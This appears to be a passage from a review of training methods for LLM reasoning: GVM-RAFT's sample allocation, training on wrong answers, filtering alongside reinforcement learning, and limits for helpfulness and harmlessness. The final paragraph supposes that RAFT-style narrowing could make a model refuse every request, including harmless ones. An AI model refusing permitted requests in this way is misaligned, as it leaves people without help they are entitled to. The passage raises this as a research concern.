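RAFT normally samples the same number of responses to every prompt. Easy prompts then produce plenty of right answers, and hard ones produce few or none, which makes the gradient for hard prompts noisy. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) address this in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*. Their method, GVM-RAFT, divides a fixed sampling budget so as to minimise a bound on the gradient's variance. The number of samples for prompt $i$ is

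$$n_i \;\propto\; \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i + \alpha / p_i^{\,\beta-1}}}$$

where $p_i$ is the policy's success rate on the prompt, $G_i$ is the typical size of the gradient from a right answer, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings. With $\alpha = 0$ and equal gradients, a prompt that the policy solves 4% of the time gets three times as many samples as one it solves 36% of the time.

The $\alpha$ term keeps the method from wasting samples on prompts the model almost never solves. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 2$, for example, a prompt with a 10% success rate gets 1.6 times as many samples as one with a 50% success rate, while a prompt with a 0.5% success rate gets half as many as the 50% prompt. GVM-RAFT averages the gradient over each prompt's correct answers, so extra samples make the gradient more accurate without giving the prompt more weight.

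Yao and colleagues estimate $p_i$ and $G_i$ from a first batch of responses and update the allocation every ten training steps. They applied the method to both RAFT++ and GRPO and report average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT++ | 36.4% | 49.1% |
| RAFT++ with GVM | 39.6% | 49.1% |
| GRPO | 38.1% | 49.1% |
| GRPO with GVM | 40.4% | 49.9% |

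GVM helped the smaller model but hardly changed the larger one's final accuracy. On the smaller model, RAFT++ with GVM reached a given accuracy in a quarter to half as many training steps. This overstates the saving, because the step count excludes the computation used for the first batch of responses. The tie between RAFT++ and GRPO at 7 billion parameters agrees with Xiong and colleagues' result, although several of the same researchers worked on both papers.

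### What do wrong answers add?

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one version of each model only on its right answers, as RAFT does, and another only on its wrong answers, to make those answers less likely. They used 7,500 mathematics problems for training, with eight responses to each.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on right answers improved pass@1, but the model gained less from additional attempts than the others did, and beyond eight attempts it did worse than the base model. Training only on wrong answers improved on the base model for nearly every number of attempts up to 256, and often matched PPO and GRPO.

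The difference was larger with Qwen3-4B, which was trained and tested with its long reasoning mode switched off. On the MATH benchmark, training on wrong answers gave a pass@1 of 94.0%, about the same as GRPO's 93.9% and close to the 94.5% the model scores with its reasoning mode on. Training on right answers alone didn't improve the model.

Zhu and colleagues explain this using the next-token probabilities. Rewarding a token raises its score and lowers the scores of all the others, including some that would also have led to a right answer. Penalising a token lowers its score and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. The policy therefore moves towards the other tokens that were already likely, which works only if those tokens are good alternatives.

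That condition may explain why Xiong and colleagues found some wrong answers harmful to training. Their Llama model was weak. If it solves a problem a quarter of the time, all four of its sampled answers will be wrong 32% of the time, and training that makes those answers less likely may well make other wrong answers more likely. The Qwen models in the other study solved most of their problems, so they seldom got every answer wrong.

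Training on wrong answers can help variety without teaching a model to solve new problems. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The untrained model solved 98% of 100 problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with about 96% for the GRPO models and 94–96% for the models trained by rejection sampling.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) relies on wrong answers even more heavily. It treats a checker's verdict of "wrong" as trustworthy but doesn't directly reinforce the answers that pass. On both models tested, its method had the best average pass@16 of the reinforcement-learning methods. It came first in nine of ten combinations of model and benchmark, and second to GRPO in the other, where the checker missed the most wrong answers. RAFT imitates everything that passes, so it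 would be a poor fit for a checker that misses wrong answers.

The kind of wrong answers used in training also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn much more from near misses than from random errors, and it trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

Filtering by final answer alone discards every solution with a wrong answer, even though such solutions can be worth imitating. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,000 long solutions from a stronger reasoning model, all with wrong final answers. The resulting model scored about 42% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 10% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Training on the same number of solutions with right answers did better by 5 to 10 points. Much of the gain from the wrong solutions presumably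 came from learning to check work and try other approaches, which the stronger model's solutions demonstrate even when the final answer is wrong.

### Filtering beside reinforcement learning

Developers can use both approaches. Yao and colleagues describe RAFT-style training as widely used after pretraining, citing Meta's reports on its Llama models among their examples. Filtering can also come after reinforcement learning, as it did for Kwai Keye-VL 1.5.

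RAFT's weaknesses matter less in this role because reinforcement learning has already produced a model that often answers well, so RAFT doesn't have to find good responses among a weak model's samples.

### Why these results may not carry over to helpfulness and harmlessness

None of these experiments settles which method makes a more helpful or less harmful assistant. Software can't check whether advice is good, so training has to rely on a reward model or another judge, which makes errors. The experiments also used models of at most 14 billion parameters.

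*EAPO* (2026) provides some evidence from beyond tasks with checkable answers. It trained Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions and found the same pattern as in mathematics. Training only on good responses quickly reduced variety and shortened responses, while training only on bad ones preserved variety, lengthened responses and raised the reward faster. However, longer, more varied responses aren't necessarily more helpful.

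Varied responses may even be a drawback when the goal is harmlessness. Pass@64 counts a mathematics problem as solved if any of 64 attempts is right, but one harmful answer in 64 attempts at a dangerous request is a failure. A model that responds safely 99% of the time has a 47% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in 64 independent attempts. RAFT's tendency to narrow a model's responses could therefore be useful if it leaves only safe ones, but it could also make the model refuse every request, including harmless ones.
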